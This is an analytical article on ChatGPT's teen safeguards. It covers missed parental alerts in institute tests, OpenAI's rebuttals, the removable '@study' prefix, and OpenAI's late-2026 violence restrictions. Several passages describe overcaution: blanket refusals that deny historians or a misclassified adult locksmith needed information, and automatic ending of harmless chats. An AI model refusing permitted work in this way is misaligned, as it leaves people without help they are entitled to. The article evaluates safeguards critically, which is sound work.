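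To find out what triggers an alert, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although the testers were explicit from the start. One asked for help cutting themselves more deeply, and another asked for a plan to end their life.

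Four alerts did arrive during the much longer mental health tests, two before the launch and two after. The first two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the later two came within an hour of testing on those subjects. None gave the time of the conversation. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time might not trigger an alert.

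OpenAI offers another explanation in a statement quoted in KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, arguing that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to a help page. According to Yeni Şafak's *ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk,' study warns*, the institute had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features had fully launched, but that doesn't establish whether each pair of accounts had finished linking.

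The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It doesn't say how many were in each group, which would largely decide the argument. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, the absence of alerts from them would still be compatible with a system that sends an alert in up to about 39% of such conversations. Most parents would expect a much higher rate when a child asks for a suicide plan, so OpenAI's objection weakens the finding but doesn't show that the feature works well enough. A three-hour gap that parents don't know about is also a fault.

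OpenAI's reply on referrals is harder to assess. The company told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the test period. This and the institute's results could both be correct, because ChatGPT might have shown more hotlines to people who didn't need them, as it did with the ADHD prompts. To settle this, OpenAI would need to report how often ChatGPT showed a hotline when a clinician thought one was necessary.

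Only OpenAI can measure what happens across millions of real accounts, but it chooses which results to publish, and outsiders can't check them. Outside testers can define a good response in advance and report failures. Those failures are enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard works reliably, but they don't show how common such failures are. Users' reports are most useful for revealing what a company hasn't announced, such as the text of Claude's reminders.

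The institute also has interests of its own. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety and receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, and the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute. These interests could bias the institute in opposite directions, but the published prompts and counts matter more than either.

The dispute is partly about how much authority a safeguard should have. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of a teenager's messages so that it gives hints instead of answers. The teenager can delete the word, and in the tests ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The institute considers this a failure, but OpenAI says the flexibility is deliberate. A visible prefix that the user can remove is an honest way to give advice, provided that parents understand it doesn't restrict the teenager.

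### The restrictions announced for November 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules about violence, which it planned to introduce over the following weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, the company had been under pressure since its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police to worrying chats connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

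ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available elsewhere, and won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". In April the company had emphasised recognising the difference between historical and dangerous talk of violence, but it has largely stopped trying to do so for this subject. This avoids misreading anyone's intentions, but it gives a historian the same restricted answer as a would-be attacker.

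ChatGPT will apply a broader limit to teenagers, withholding practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if nothing suggests violent intent. This makes mistakes in age prediction more serious. For example, an adult locksmith wrongly placed in the teen version could lose answers he needs for work until he proves his age.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more conservative about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. If someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

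Ending a harmless user's chat is a serious mistake, so the threshold for ending one should be high. A thriller writer could lose an afternoon's work, and someone who is angry and frightened may continue with a less careful assistant. OpenAI acknowledges it is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably and when to intervene. It hasn't defined those signs or published a false-alarm rate.

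Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents if it deactivates a linked teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. It now plans to notify them when it pauses an account for repeated discussion of violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September, but it did not break down the outcomes. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with relevant data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026, and updates every six months. To judge these restrictions, readers would need to know how many chats ChatGPT ended, how many of those decisions a human reviewer later considered mistaken, and how many serious threats the system missed.
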